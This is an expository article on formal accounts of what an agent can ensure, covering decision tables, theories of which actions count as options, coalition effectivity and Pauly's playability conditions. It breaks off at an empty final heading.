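# Formal accounts of what an agent can ensure

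## What does it mean for an agent to be able to ensure an outcome?

An agent can ensure an outcome when something it can do leads to that outcome whatever the rest of the world does. Decision theory, game theory and the logics of action all use this idea, under names such as ability, power and control. For example, a person can ensure that they have an umbrella when it rains by carrying one every day, but not by leaving it at home on clear mornings, even if it rarely rains later on those days.

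Everyday "can" covers more than ensuring. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018), a survey of the logics of action, gives the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of an expert darts player who is able to hit the bullseye. In Kenny's sense, an agent is able to do what it usually succeeds in doing when it tries under normal conditions. The survey lists this among the senses that logicians had not yet formalised satisfactorily. Ensuring is easier to formalise and stricter, since an agent can't ensure an outcome if there is any possible way it could fail.

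The agent is whatever chooses, such as a person, a company or a valve controller. An action is something the agent can choose at a given moment, and its action set is all the actions available to it then. The environment is everything outside the agent that helps determine the outcome, including other agents. Outcomes are the ways things may turn out, described in as much detail as the problem requires. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent may have observed. If the agent observes nothing before it acts, its policy is a single action.

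### The definition

Decision theorists often set out a choice as a table, with a row for each action, a column for each state the environment may be in, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reads the definition of ensuring off such a table. Call the action set A, the set of environment states E and the set of outcomes W, and write a·e for the outcome when the agent takes action a and the environment is in state e. A set S of outcomes is ensurable if

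there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e is in S.

In the table, this means that at least one row has all its outcomes in S. The definition uses sets of outcomes because most of what people want to guarantee, such as "nobody gets hurt", is true of many outcomes. The order of the two clauses also matters, because the agent has to choose a single action that works in every column.

An agent can prevent S if some row contains no member of S, which is the same as being able to ensure that S does not hold. S is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it. The rows that ensure S are always different from the rows that prevent it, since no single action can put the outcome both inside S and outside it.

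### A tank with four settings

Suppose a controller sets a water tank's valve to one of four settings. The supply pump is either on or off, and the controller does not detect which.

| Setting | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| open | flood | normal |
| half | normal | normal |
| shut | normal | dry |
| drain | dry | dry |

Every cell in the "half" row is "normal", so the controller can ensure a normal level. It can also prevent one by draining, so a normal level is controllable. A dry tank is controllable too, because "drain" ensures it and "half" prevents it. The controller can prevent a flood with any setting except "open", but it cannot ensure one, because the "open" row also contains a "normal". With the valve open, whether the tank floods depends on the pump.

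Three outcomes form eight sets, including the empty set. The controller can ensure six of them, all except the empty set and the set containing only "flood". Four of the six are controllable, in two complementary pairs: "normal" and "not normal", and "dry" and "not dry".

Two of the six are on the list only because they contain a smaller ensurable set. For example, the controller ensures "flood or dry" by draining, though draining never causes a flood. If a row lies inside S, it also lies inside any set that contains S, so weaker goals are at least as easy to ensure as stronger ones. Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability* that people easily get the negative version backwards. A controller that cannot ensure "normal or dry" cannot ensure "normal" either, but the converse can fail.

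This property, called upward closure, means that an agent with any available action can ensure whatever is bound to happen, including that two and two make four. Logicians have disagreed about whether to accept this odd consequence. Herzig and colleagues describe a family of logics of "bringing it about" in which no agent can bring about a logical truth. In coalition logic, a formal language for what agents and groups of agents can force, it is an axiom that everyone can ensure a logical truth. Coalition logic's approach keeps the definition simple, and the notion of control avoids most of the oddity, since nobody controls the inevitable if nobody can prevent it.

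### "And" and "or"

An agent may be able to ensure A and able to ensure B without being able to ensure "A and B". The tank controller can ensure that the tank is not dry by choosing "half", and can ensure that the level is not normal by choosing "drain". Only a flood is both not dry and not normal, and the controller cannot ensure a flood. The two abilities depend on different rows, and the controller can choose only one row. In Wang's minimal example, one agent has two actions, each leading to its own outcome, and can ensure either outcome but not both together. However, an agent that can ensure "A and B" can also ensure each separately, because every outcome in the row that ensures "A and B" satisfies both.

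An agent can ensure an "or" statement without being able to ensure either of its parts. Suppose the valve has jammed and "open" is the controller's only setting. The controller now ensures "flood or normal", because its one row contains only those outcomes. But it cannot ensure a flood, since the pump may be off, or a normal level, since the pump may be on. Wang calls this coarse-grained control, where the agent can guarantee that some member of a set comes about but cannot determine which.

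An agent that cannot ensure an outcome may also be unable to prevent it. The jammed controller, for example, can neither ensure a flood nor prevent one.

### What an agent can ensure and what it will do

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gives an early formal account of the difference between what an agent can do and what it will do. It models the world as a set of simple machines that send numbers to one another in synchronized steps. A machine can bring about a state if the whole system would reach that state when some sequence of signals replaced the machine's own outputs.

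In one example, three machines all start in state 0. Machine 1 sends a 2 on the first step and a 1 on every later step. Machine 2 adds whatever it receives to its own state, so it passes through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never reaches state 1. If the wire from machine 1 is cut and a 1 is fed in at the start instead, machine 2 goes to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, although it never will. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1's opening 2 arrives whatever machine 3 sends.

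All three machines are deterministic, so one might object that they can only do what they actually do. McCarthy and Hayes replied that while a machine is deciding by reasoning, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it is right to count as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. Later work also separates what an agent could do from what it does. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) models only what the agent could do, leaving out both what it does and what it should do.

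For the same reason, a good record is weak evidence of ability. If the pump happens to stay off for a month, the level is normal every day, even though the jammed controller could not have ensured it.

### Possible outcomes and good bets

In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) distinguish what an action *ensures* from what it *enables*. An action ensures a result if the result holds in every outcome the action may have, and enables it if the result holds in at least one. The action "Open" enables a flood but ensures only "flood or normal". In these terms, an agent is unable to prevent a result exactly when every action it has enables that result.

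Expected value, unlike ensuring, requires probabilities. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a driver who must choose between a seaside road and a highway. Numbers in the example represent how much she likes each result.

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She can ensure a result worth at least 5 by taking the highway, while the seaside road guarantees only 1. But the seaside road has the higher expected value whenever sun is more than twice as likely as rain. If the chance of rain is 10%, of cloud 20% and of sun 70%, for example, its expected value is 6. Always choosing the option whose worst result is best is a cautious rule, and someone can accept the definition of ensuring without accepting that rule.

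### What every account has to fix

Whether an agent can ensure an outcome S is well defined only once we specify what the agent knows when it acts, what the environment may do, and which actions the agent has.

What an agent can ensure depends partly on what it knows when it acts. Suppose the tank controller has only two settings, "open" and "shut". Neither guarantees a normal level, because "open" floods the tank when the pump is on and "shut" runs it dry when the pump is off. If a sensor lets the controller see the pump before it sets the valve, the policy "shut if the pump is on, open if it is off" gives a normal level either way. The valve, the pump and the settings haven't changed, but each policy now counts as a row, and two settings with two possible readings make four policies. Even without the sensor, there was a right setting for each state of the pump, but the definition requires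 a single choice that is right for both, and the controller had none.

Garrabrant's slides give another small example. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rain or sun, so there are four possible outcomes. If the agent decides without knowing the weather, it can ensure seven sets of outcomes and control two, namely having an umbrella and not having one. If it knows the weather, it can ensure nine and control four. The two additional sets it can control are having an umbrella exactly when it rains and having one exactly when it does not.

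McCarthy and Hayes offered two definitions of "can" and said they did not know which was preferable. The first requires the machine's outputs to work regardless of the signals coming in from outside, while the second lets the outputs depend on the signals it receives. A further question is whether the agent must know that it has the winning action. In Li and Ju's account it need not, so an action may be available to an agent that is unaware of it.

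Each possible environment is a column in the table. Adding a column gives every action one more case in which it has to succeed, so it can reduce what the agent can ensure but never increase it. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The meteor outcome then appears in every row, so any set the agent can ensure must include it and any set the agent can prevent must exclude it. As a result, the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, it has an umbrella. Most practical guarantees are conditional in this way, with the excluded disasters left unstated.

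The columns also include what other agents do. Li and Ju describe two colleagues, Adam and Bob, trapped in a laboratory with leaking toxic gas and a mask for each. Adam can ensure that he himself survives. He cannot ensure that both survive, because Bob may do nothing, but Adam can prevent this outcome by leaving his own mask off. What a group such as Adam and Bob can ensure by acting together needs a separate definition.

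A completed table also carries three assumptions: it has at least one row, every row meets every column, and each cell holds exactly one outcome. Li and Ju argue that the corresponding assumptions of standard coalition logic are too strong in general: an agent may have no action available, the actions of two agents may exclude each other, and the same combination of actions may turn out in more than one way. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) shows when the assumptions are reasonable. If doing nothing counts as an action, there is always a row. If actions are attempts, one agent's attempt need not rule out another's. If nature counts as a player, its move determines whatever the agents' actions leave open. For example, a tank valve that sometimes sticks can be handled by adding a column for "the valve sticks".

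The action set matters most of the three. Without the action "half", the original tank controller can no longer ensure a normal level, although "normal" still appears in two cells. In an example from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, a driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, which raises the result she can guarantee from 5 to 6. Adding an action never removes an outcome the agent could already ensure, because the old rows are all still there. An agent with no actions can ensure nothing, not even an inevitable outcome. So whoever lists the actions largely determines what the agent can ensure. Philosophers disagree about which actions belong on the list, and an agent whose policy was produced by training may have no such list.

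## Which actions belong in an agent's set?

Decision theorists call each item on the list an option. They rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the option. We can calculate this sum for any statement, including one that nobody can act on. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. This statement has very high expected utility, yet there is no sense in which that person ought now to bring it about. So the theory needs a rule for which statements count as options. The same rule determines which rows go into the table when we ask what an agent can ensure.

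### Acts as functions, propositions and partitions

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage defined an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, which means a rule that pairs each state with one outcome. In one of his examples, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl pairs "good" with a six-egg omelette and "rotten" with no omelette. Breaking it into a saucer first pairs "good" with a six-egg omelette and "rotten" with a five-egg omelette, with a saucer to wash in both cases. Each of these functions is a row of a table like the one for the water tank.

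Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, observes that Savage's definition doesn't restrict which kinds of act it covers. Claims about what an agent can ensure need such a restriction. For example, one function assigns a six-egg omelette to both states of the egg. If that function counted as one of the cook's acts, the cook could ensure a six-egg omelette even if the egg were rotten, and by the same reasoning any agent could ensure anything. A function belongs in the table only if something the agent can do has those results, and the definition doesn't specify what the agent can do.

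In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation between acts and states. He treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions to which the agent assigns probabilities. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases, such as "I take a bottle of red wine to the party". This lets a theorist represent how an act and a state bear on each other's probability. The definition leaves open how detailed the proposition may be, since someone who takes red wine to a party also makes it true that he takes wine, and that he takes that particular bottle.

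David Lewis proposed in 1981 that an agent's options are as detailed as the agent's control allows. He defined them using a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true in any possible case. The partition is the agent's set of options if the agent can make any one of its propositions true at will, but cannot make anything more specific than one of them true at will.

Schwarz objects to this in *What are our options?* that the agent can always make true something more specific. Suppose he can raise his hand at will, and that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. By raising his hand he also makes true "I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon", so "I raise my hand" is not specific enough to be an option. The same goes for everything else he can do. All his options would then entail that Caesar crossed, and they would not form a partition, because they leave out the cases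 where Caesar did not cross. If raising his hand meant betting that Caesar crossed, the bet would look safe even if he had no idea whether Caesar did, because every option would entail the crossing.

Schwarz's first repair was to say that no option may entail a fact that is outside the agent's control and of which the agent is unsure. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz later judged a version of this repair too weak. In his example, Bob faces a button that is a light switch, but he isn't certain that it is. The repair seemed to Schwarz to allow the odd option "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch". However, the repair looks too strong rather than too weak. "Bob presses the button" entails "Bob presses the button or it is a light switch", which is true whatever Bob does, because the button is a light switch, and Bob is unsure of it. The repair therefore rules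 out simply pressing the button, which any list of Bob's options should include.

### When the action itself may fail

Pollock raises a different worry. He argues that maximising expected utility is reasonable only for actions that cannot fail, an assumption he calls action omnipotence. In his example, someone is choosing between going to a film and staying home with a book. The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. With some illustrative values, say 10 for the film, 6 for the book and 1 for a wasted hour at the bus stop, the options compare like this:

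| Option | Buses running | Strike | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the film | 10 | cannot happen | 10 |
| try to go to the film | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| stay home | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The score for "go to the film" weights each outcome by its probability given that the person goes. If she goes, she has not spent the evening at a bus stop, so the option scores 10 whether the chance of a strike is 1% or 99%. The score for "try to go" accounts for a possible strike, and with these values it is higher than the book's score only if the chance of a bus is above five in nine.

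Practical decision analysts replace "go" with "try to go", and Pollock once favoured this too. The replacement also handles simpler actions than a trip to the cinema. Suppose you will get ten dollars for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes' time, or a hundred for wiggling your right one, which is paralysed now and may not recover by then. "Wiggle the right finger" scores a hundred dollars however poor the prospects of recovery. "Try to wiggle the right finger" scores a hundred dollars multiplied by the chance of success, so it is better than wiggling the left finger only if that chance exceeds one in ten.

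Pollock gave up on using attempts as the actions in an agent's set because people cannot always try. Suppose he shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator and asks you to paint it red. He thinks that nothing you could do would even count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. You still can't try if he tricked you and the block is safe, but if he burned it and you believe that it sits in front of a set of paint sprayers, you can try by throwing the switch. Time also passes between any decision and the action, so a commander may decide to attack with an aeroplane that the enemy destroys before she can use it.

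Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that a person can try to do something even while believing that success is impossible, which would make trying to paint the burned block possible after all. They also argue that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. Their argument doesn't resolve the aeroplane example, though. A commander who dies before the attack never tries to try, so her calculation must still account somewhere for the chance that she will be unable to try.

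Pollock enters it by changing the formula. Multiplying the expected value of trying by the chance of being able to try doesn't work. Suppose you get ten dollars whatever happens. Doing A brings ten more, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Doing B brings one more and is certain to be possible. A is clearly the better choice, yet the simple product gives 10 for A (half of 20) and 11 for B. The mistake is to discount the ten dollars that were coming anyway. Pollock discounts only what the attempt adds:

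expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil, given can try A)]

Here P is probability, EV is expected value, and "nil" means doing none of the alternatives. In the example, A now scores 5 and B scores 1.

Pollock then proves that this formula ranks actions in the same order as the ordinary expected values of certain conditional policies. The policy for A is to try A if the agent gets the chance, and otherwise to do none of the alternatives. For the two actions above, the policies are worth 15 and 11 dollars. On his view, to choose an ordinary action is to adopt such a policy. The policy covers the case in which the agent never gets to try, so the agent no longer needs a guarantee that the action is available.

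### Hedden's case for decisions

Hedden takes the opposite course and looks for options that the agent can be sure of having. He is interested in what a person ought to do given their beliefs. If you have good reason to believe that some pills are painkillers, you ought in this sense to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are rat poison. He sets three constraints on options:

- Ability: if something is an option for an agent, the agent is able to do it.
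- Belief: if something is an option for an agent, the agent believes that she is able to do it.
- Supervenience: any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best because it would avoid a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can, since the water is fast and up to mid-thigh. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. So her options cannot be everything she is able to do. They also cannot be everything she believes she is able to do, because if she overestimated her strength, it could turn out that she ought to do something impossible.

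Hedden rejects combining the two and counting only what an agent knows she can do. Suppose Jane and Twin Jane have exactly the same beliefs and desires, and both are confident that they can ford their creeks, but only Jane is strong enough. Jane knows that she can ford her creek, while Twin Jane merely believes it. On this proposal, fording would be an option for Jane but not for Twin Jane, although neither could tell which of the two she was.

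Hedden himself proposes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek, walk upstream or turn back. The proposal meets the supervenience constraint if the decisions open to a person depend only on her mind, and Hedden thinks any attractive theory of decisions implies that they do. For example, on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, you can decide to do anything that you don't believe you would fail to do.

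Pollock considered including decisions but rejected them because deciding has effects of its own. His decision to run for Congress might anger his wife even if running would not, since she could get excited about the campaign. He thought such effects were irrelevant to whether he should run. Hedden thinks they support including decisions. Suppose you would like to stay home from church and believe that God punishes people who decide to stay home but not people who oversleep. If you would most likely miss church by oversleeping, staying home has a good expected utility, but that is no reason to stay home on purpose. Hedden has the stronger argument when the agent is choosing now, because she cannot get the outcome without making the decision.

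### Koon's reply

Hedden's view faces a difficulty because something outside a person may interfere with her decisions too. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an agent secretly watched by someone who will step in if the agent is about to make the wrong choice. In a similar case, a demon will strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You seem unable to decide to turn left, and nothing in your mind reveals this. Hedden replied that a person in this position can't exercise her rational capacities, so the question of what she rationally ought to do doesn't arise.

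Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, thinks that it does arise. In his example, a man with some savings can decide to invest them, buy lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect his brain only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He doesn't want to die, and he buys the tickets. Surely he should have invested, and the angel's presence doesn't excuse him. Hedden later narrowed his claim to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best. Koon answers with an imp who blocks only investing. A man who then picks the woodchipper over the tickets is still acting irrationally. So people watched in this way still have options, and which ones they have depends on the angel or the imp.

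Koon then argues that nobody needs a demon to get the same result:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards, perhaps under an unseen bus.
2. The duplicate cannot carry out any option, because even making a decision takes time.
3. By the ability constraint, the duplicate therefore has no options.
4. By the supervenience constraint, the original agent has no options that the duplicate lacks.
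5. So no agent ever has any options, except perhaps a godlike one that can act in no time at all.

People plainly have options, so one of the constraints must be rejected. Koon keeps the ability constraint, because without it a person could be at fault for failing to end all war this instant. Koon therefore rejects supervenience, which removes the main reason for confining options to the mind.

Instead of decisions, Koon proposes what he calls exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. Each option specifies what the smallest units under the agent's conscious control will all do over the next short interval. For a human being, these units are typically single muscles and mental faculties. Any two options differ in what at least one unit does, so they exclude each other, and there is only one correct way to list them. Koon accepts that the list is far too long for anyone to write out, but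 points out that a complete list of decisions would be just as long, since one can also decide on each way of holding one's body.

He admits that his view has an awkward consequence. Suppose the man with the savings believes he could invest, doesn't know about the imp, and freely buys lottery tickets. Investing was never open to him, so he took the best option he had and escapes a criticism he seems to deserve.

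### What a defender of Hedden can say

A defender can deny that deciding takes time. If a decision is instantaneous, the duplicate can make one before the bus arrives. Koon reports that Hedden thinks ideally rational agents would need no time to meet the demands of rationality. But Koon's argument is about whether ordinary agents like us have any options, and we do need time.

Schwarz gives a more promising answer in *The Mystery of Agency*. He suggests that "ought" and "can" depend on which possibilities a speaker is properly ignoring. We readily say that a doctor ought to give a patient a certain drug, but if someone mentions that she might be about to have a seizure, we are more inclined to say only that she ought to try. If we ignore the possibility of sudden death, duplicates who are about to die don't count when we ask whether people with the same mind have the same options, which blocks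 Koon's argument. The drawback is that supervenience then has exceptions. Schwarz adds that nobody can properly ignore what is actually the case, so the woman in front of the bus still has no options.

Schwarz also describes a robot that chooses among motor commands, which are primitive items in its database. The robot may be unsure what a command will do, because a wall may be in the way of its arm, but doubting whether it can issue the command would be of little use. If it suspected that a demon would block the command, it could only consider trying to issue it, and the same doubt would arise about trying. A designer might therefore sensibly build the robot to treat every command as available. Hedden's constraints fit the list as this robot represents it, but they do not guarantee that the list is accurate, since a flat battery makes commands unavailable without changing the robot's beliefs.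 The represented list may be the right one for working out how the robot should choose, but Koon is right that the list depends partly on the world when the question is what the robot can ensure.

### Schwarz's "can" and his virtual options

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) works with both lists and asks how they should fit together. He begins with the acts that an agent can in fact perform. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they want or believe, but a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on what she wants and believes. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. In his sense, an agent can do something if and only if some available decision would result in her doing it. The definition requires a decision because beliefs also vary with one's psychology, yet nobody can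 come to believe by an act of will that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

This "can" is weaker than ensuring, because it depends only on what a decision would bring about in the environment's actual state, not in the other states the environment might be in. The earlier tank controller had no sensor and only the settings "open" and "shut". If the pump happens to be on, deciding to shut the valve would produce a normal level, so in Schwarz's sense the controller can produce one, although it cannot ensure one.

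The options that the agent compares must then describe these acts in a suitable way. Schwarz proposes three conditions, which are easy to see in the case of the hiker at the junction:

- Ability: a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true. A list that includes "lift off into the sky" breaks this condition.
- Cover: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option whose choice would make it true. A list that has only "turn left" breaks it.
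- Maximality: no option entails another option. A list with both "turn left" and "turn left or right" breaks it.

He doesn't claim to prove these conditions, and they are not sufficient. Suppose you find a bush on a walk and wonder whether to eat one of its berries. They are blueberries, but you think they may be poisonous tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" is something you can do, but it should not count as an option. The probability of poisoning given that you eat a blueberry is about zero, so treating it as an option would lead you to eat the berry even if you were nearly sure it was tutsan. "Eat something" is too general, since it doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in your bag.

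Requiring only that the agent be certain she can make an option true admits too many options, as Schwarz shows. If you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other tutsan, you can be certain that some available decision would lead to your eating the blueberry, without knowing which decision that is. A stricter requirement is that you could rationally become certain of the option merely by deciding on it. This rules out "eat the blueberry", but it is very hard to satisfy. You can't become certain even of "I raise my arm" by deciding to raise it, because your arm might fail.

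Decisions, as ordinarily described, don't solve the problem. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so is in effect choosing between thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all of these combinations, while "I decide to apply this exact combination of forces" fits only one, and the marksman doesn't know which. If applying an exact combination were an option for him, and we offered him a prize for choosing one that we specified in numbers, he would be irrational not to win it.

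Schwarz solves this by inventing propositions. For each internal state X that controls the agent's behaviour, he adds a new element X\* to the agent's probability space. X\* is a tag with no descriptive content, so it does not mean "I decide to move left". It is linked to X only by a mechanism that produces X whenever the agent chooses X\*. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow that choice. A robot might give a 90% probability to moving left given X\* and 10% to staying where it is, and revise both numbers when it learns that the floor is slippery.

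These "virtual" options meet the conditions. The tags are logically independent. Every available decision has a tag, however finely the decisions differ. Choosing X\* can make the agent certain of it without making them certain of anything about the world. Demons remain a problem because a demon can make a control state unavailable while its tag stays in the agent's probability space. Schwarz sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He admits that Ability then holds only because he has excluded the possible counterexamples.

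### Options that depend on later choices

All these accounts also need a rule for actions that require the agent's later cooperation. In an example that Hedden adapts from earlier work, a professor receives an invitation to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, worse to decline, and worst to accept and never write it. The professor believes that if he accepts, he will never write it. He ought to decline if his only options are to accept or to decline, but he ought to accept if "accept and write" is also an option. Hedden avoids this conflict by counting only present decisions as options. On this view, the professor ought to decide to decline.

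Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* keeps actions as options but restricts them to the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by the agent at the time. Options can include plans that extend into the future, which Hedden's view treats only as things to decide on, as long as the agent can secure them now. Roughly, if the professor would put off writing the article no matter what he resolved today, then he cannot now secure writing it, even if he could sit down and write on each later day.

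### What follows for claims about ensuring

On Jeffrey's definition, if the buses are in fact running, the film-goer can make "I go to the film" true. That action therefore gets its own row, and because she sees the film in every cell of that row, she can ensure that she sees it. But this follows only from the wording of the action, which already includes her arrival. Lewis's definition makes the problem worse, because her options would also entail that the buses are running, along with every other fact she cannot change.

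On Pollock's account, the row is "try to go if you can try". She doesn't see the film in that row's strike column, so she cannot ensure that she sees it. She can ensure only that she sees it if she is able to try and nothing stops her. On Hedden's view, she can ensure that she decides to go, but she can ensure that she sees the film only if this follows from her decision in every state of the environment. Anyone who claims that she can ensure more has to say which states they are leaving out. Similarly, Jane cannot ensure that she gets across the creek as long as the table has a column in which the current is too strong for her.

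On Koon's view, an agent can ensure an outcome only if her movements lead to it in every column and she really has those movements available. She can't check the second condition by looking inward, so she may be wrong about what she can ensure even if her reasoning is sound. Similarly, on Schwarz's view, an agent knows its own options perfectly as tags but has to learn what each one does, so a guarantee about the world depends on how well it has learned. Under Portmore's restriction, an agent can ensure a result that needs several steps only if it can secure all of those steps now. A later self that may not cooperate counts as part of the environment, as the bus drivers do.

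The safest practice is to describe each action without assuming that it succeeds, and to include whatever could make it fail in the columns. Fewer outcomes are then guaranteed, since almost any action can fail because of something like a strike, a seizure or a slippery floor. Anyone who claims a guarantee must therefore name the mishaps they have excluded.

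## What can one agent or a group ensure against everyone else?

In the tables so far, one agent chooses the row and everything else settles the column. Often the column depends on the choices of other agents, who may act together. Game theorists describe such situations with a game form, which specifies the agents, at least one action for each, and a single outcome for every combination of their actions. It leaves out the agents' preferences, which affect what they will do but not what they can force.

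In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini use the standard example of two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They end up together at Bach, together at Stravinsky, or apart. A person who chooses Bach rules out "together at Stravinsky" but can't determine which of the other two outcomes occurs.

An effectivity function gives, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes that coalition can force. A coalition is any set of agents who choose their actions jointly, including a single agent or none.

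| Coalition | Sets of outcomes it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody | "Bach, Stravinsky or apart" |
| either person alone | "Bach or apart"; "Stravinsky or apart"; "Bach, Stravinsky or apart" |
| both people | every set with at least one outcome in it |

The empty coalition has no members and so nothing to choose, and its row lists what happens whatever anyone does. The grand coalition contains all the agents, and here it can pick any outcome. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, notes that the same kind of table for a voting procedure shows who holds a veto. The table does not record which joint action forces which set. That information matters when the boundary between agent and environment changes, and Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) try to restore it in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*.

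### Alpha- and beta-effectivity

There are two ways to define what a coalition C can force, and they differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

- C is alpha-effective for a set X if there is a joint action of C such that, for every joint action of the others, the outcome is in X.
- C is beta-effective for X if, for every joint action of the others, there is a joint action of C such that the outcome is in X.

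Alpha-effectivity applies the definition of ensuring to a group. It implies beta-effectivity, because an action that works whatever the others do is also a response to each particular thing they might do. The converse fails in matching pennies, a game in which Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same time.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | match | mismatch |
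| Ann shows tails | mismatch | match |

Ann is not alpha-effective for a match, since each of her rows contains a mismatch. But she is beta-effective for one, because for each choice Ben can make, she has a choice that matches it. Ben is likewise beta-effective but not alpha-effective for a mismatch. Their beta powers therefore conflict, and they can't both use them in the same game. Two coalitions with no members in common can't have conflicting alpha powers, because they could use them at the same time, and the outcome would then have to be in two sets that don't overlap.

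Beta-effectivity is what a coalition could ensure if it saw the others' choice before making its own. The tank controller with only the settings "open" and "shut" was in Ann's position until it got a sensor.

C is beta-effective for X exactly when the other agents have no joint action that keeps the outcome out of X whatever C does. Pauly calls an effectivity function maximal when, for every coalition and every set of outcomes, either the coalition can force the outcome to be in the set or the other agents can force it to be outside. The effectivity function of matching pennies is not maximal. In many games where the players take turns and see each other's moves, alpha-effectivity and beta-effectivity coincide.

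### What randomising can guarantee

Suppose Ann tosses her coin instead of choosing a side. The coins then match with probability ½ whether Ben shows heads or tails. If he shows heads with probability q, the chance of a match is still ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. No other method guarantees Ann more, because if she shows heads with probability p, Ben can limit the chance of a match to p by showing heads or to 1 − p by showing tails, and the smaller of these is below ½ unless p is ½. Ben can likewise guarantee himself a ½ chance of a mismatch by tossing his own coin.

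The two-setting controller can do this too. If it sets the valve by a fair coin toss, the level has a one-half chance of being normal, even if an enemy runs the pump and knows the method. This guarantee fails if the enemy learns the result of the toss before setting the pump.

John von Neumann proved the general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It covers games between two players with finitely many actions each, where one wants a score to be high and the other wants it to be low. Every such game has a number v such that the first player can randomise to keep the average score at v or above whatever the second does, and the second can randomise to keep it at v or below whatever the first does. The theorem applies to a set X of outcomes if the score is 1 when the outcome is in X and 0 otherwise, because the average score is then the probability of X. For winning, v is one half in matching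 pennies and one third in rock-paper-scissors.

Randomising thus removes the advantage of answering second, as long as the second player sees only the other's probabilities and not the action that chance picks. But with finitely many actions, v equals 1 only if the first player already had a single action that forces X, and it equals 0 only if the second player already had one that prevents X. Ann can guarantee a match only with probability one half, so in the strict sense she still can't ensure one. When a group plays the part of one player, its members need a shared random draw that their opponents cannot see, because separate coin tosses may guarantee less.

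### Pauly's conditions

Anyone can write down a list of sets for each coalition, but many such lists describe no possible game. Pauly looked for conditions that separate the lists that do from the lists that don't. He called an effectivity function "playable" if it meets these five:

- Outcome monotonicity: a coalition that can force X can also force any set that contains X.
- Liveness: no coalition can force the empty set, since something has to happen.
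- Safety: every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
- Superadditivity: if two coalitions with no member in common can force X and Y, then together they can force an outcome that is in both.
- N-maximality: if the empty coalition does not force the outcome to stay outside X, then the grand coalition can force X. In other words, everyone together can bring about anything that isn't already ruled out.

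It also follows that a coalition can force whatever any smaller coalition within it can, and that two coalitions with no members in common cannot force contradictory things. Pauly showed that if everything the whole group can force can also be forced by some member alone, then one member is a dictator, who can single out every outcome that can occur. The same person must hold this power over every outcome because if Ann could single out one and Ben a different one, superadditivity would let them force both together, which is impossible. In every game without a dictator, some coalition can force something that none of its members can force alone.

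Pauly claimed that the playable functions are exactly the alpha-effectivity functions of game forms. Half of this is easy, since checking the definitions shows that every game form meets the five conditions. The harder half is to build a game form for any playable function. Baston and Capretta, in *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*, sketch a simpler construction than Pauly's:

1. Each agent names a coalition it would like to belong to, a set of outcomes that this coalition can force according to the table, a favourite outcome from that set, and a whole number.
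2. A coalition forms if all its members named it and chose the same set as its target.
3. By superadditivity, the targets of the coalitions that form have at least one outcome in common. The result must come from this overlap.
4. The agents' numbers are a way of choosing who decides. Divide their sum by the number of agents, and the remainder picks one agent. If that agent's favourite is in the overlap, it becomes the outcome, and otherwise a default from the overlap does.

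A coalition can force its target if all its members name it. It can't force much more, because any outsider can become the one who decides by changing its own number, which changes the total.

### The gap with infinitely many outcomes

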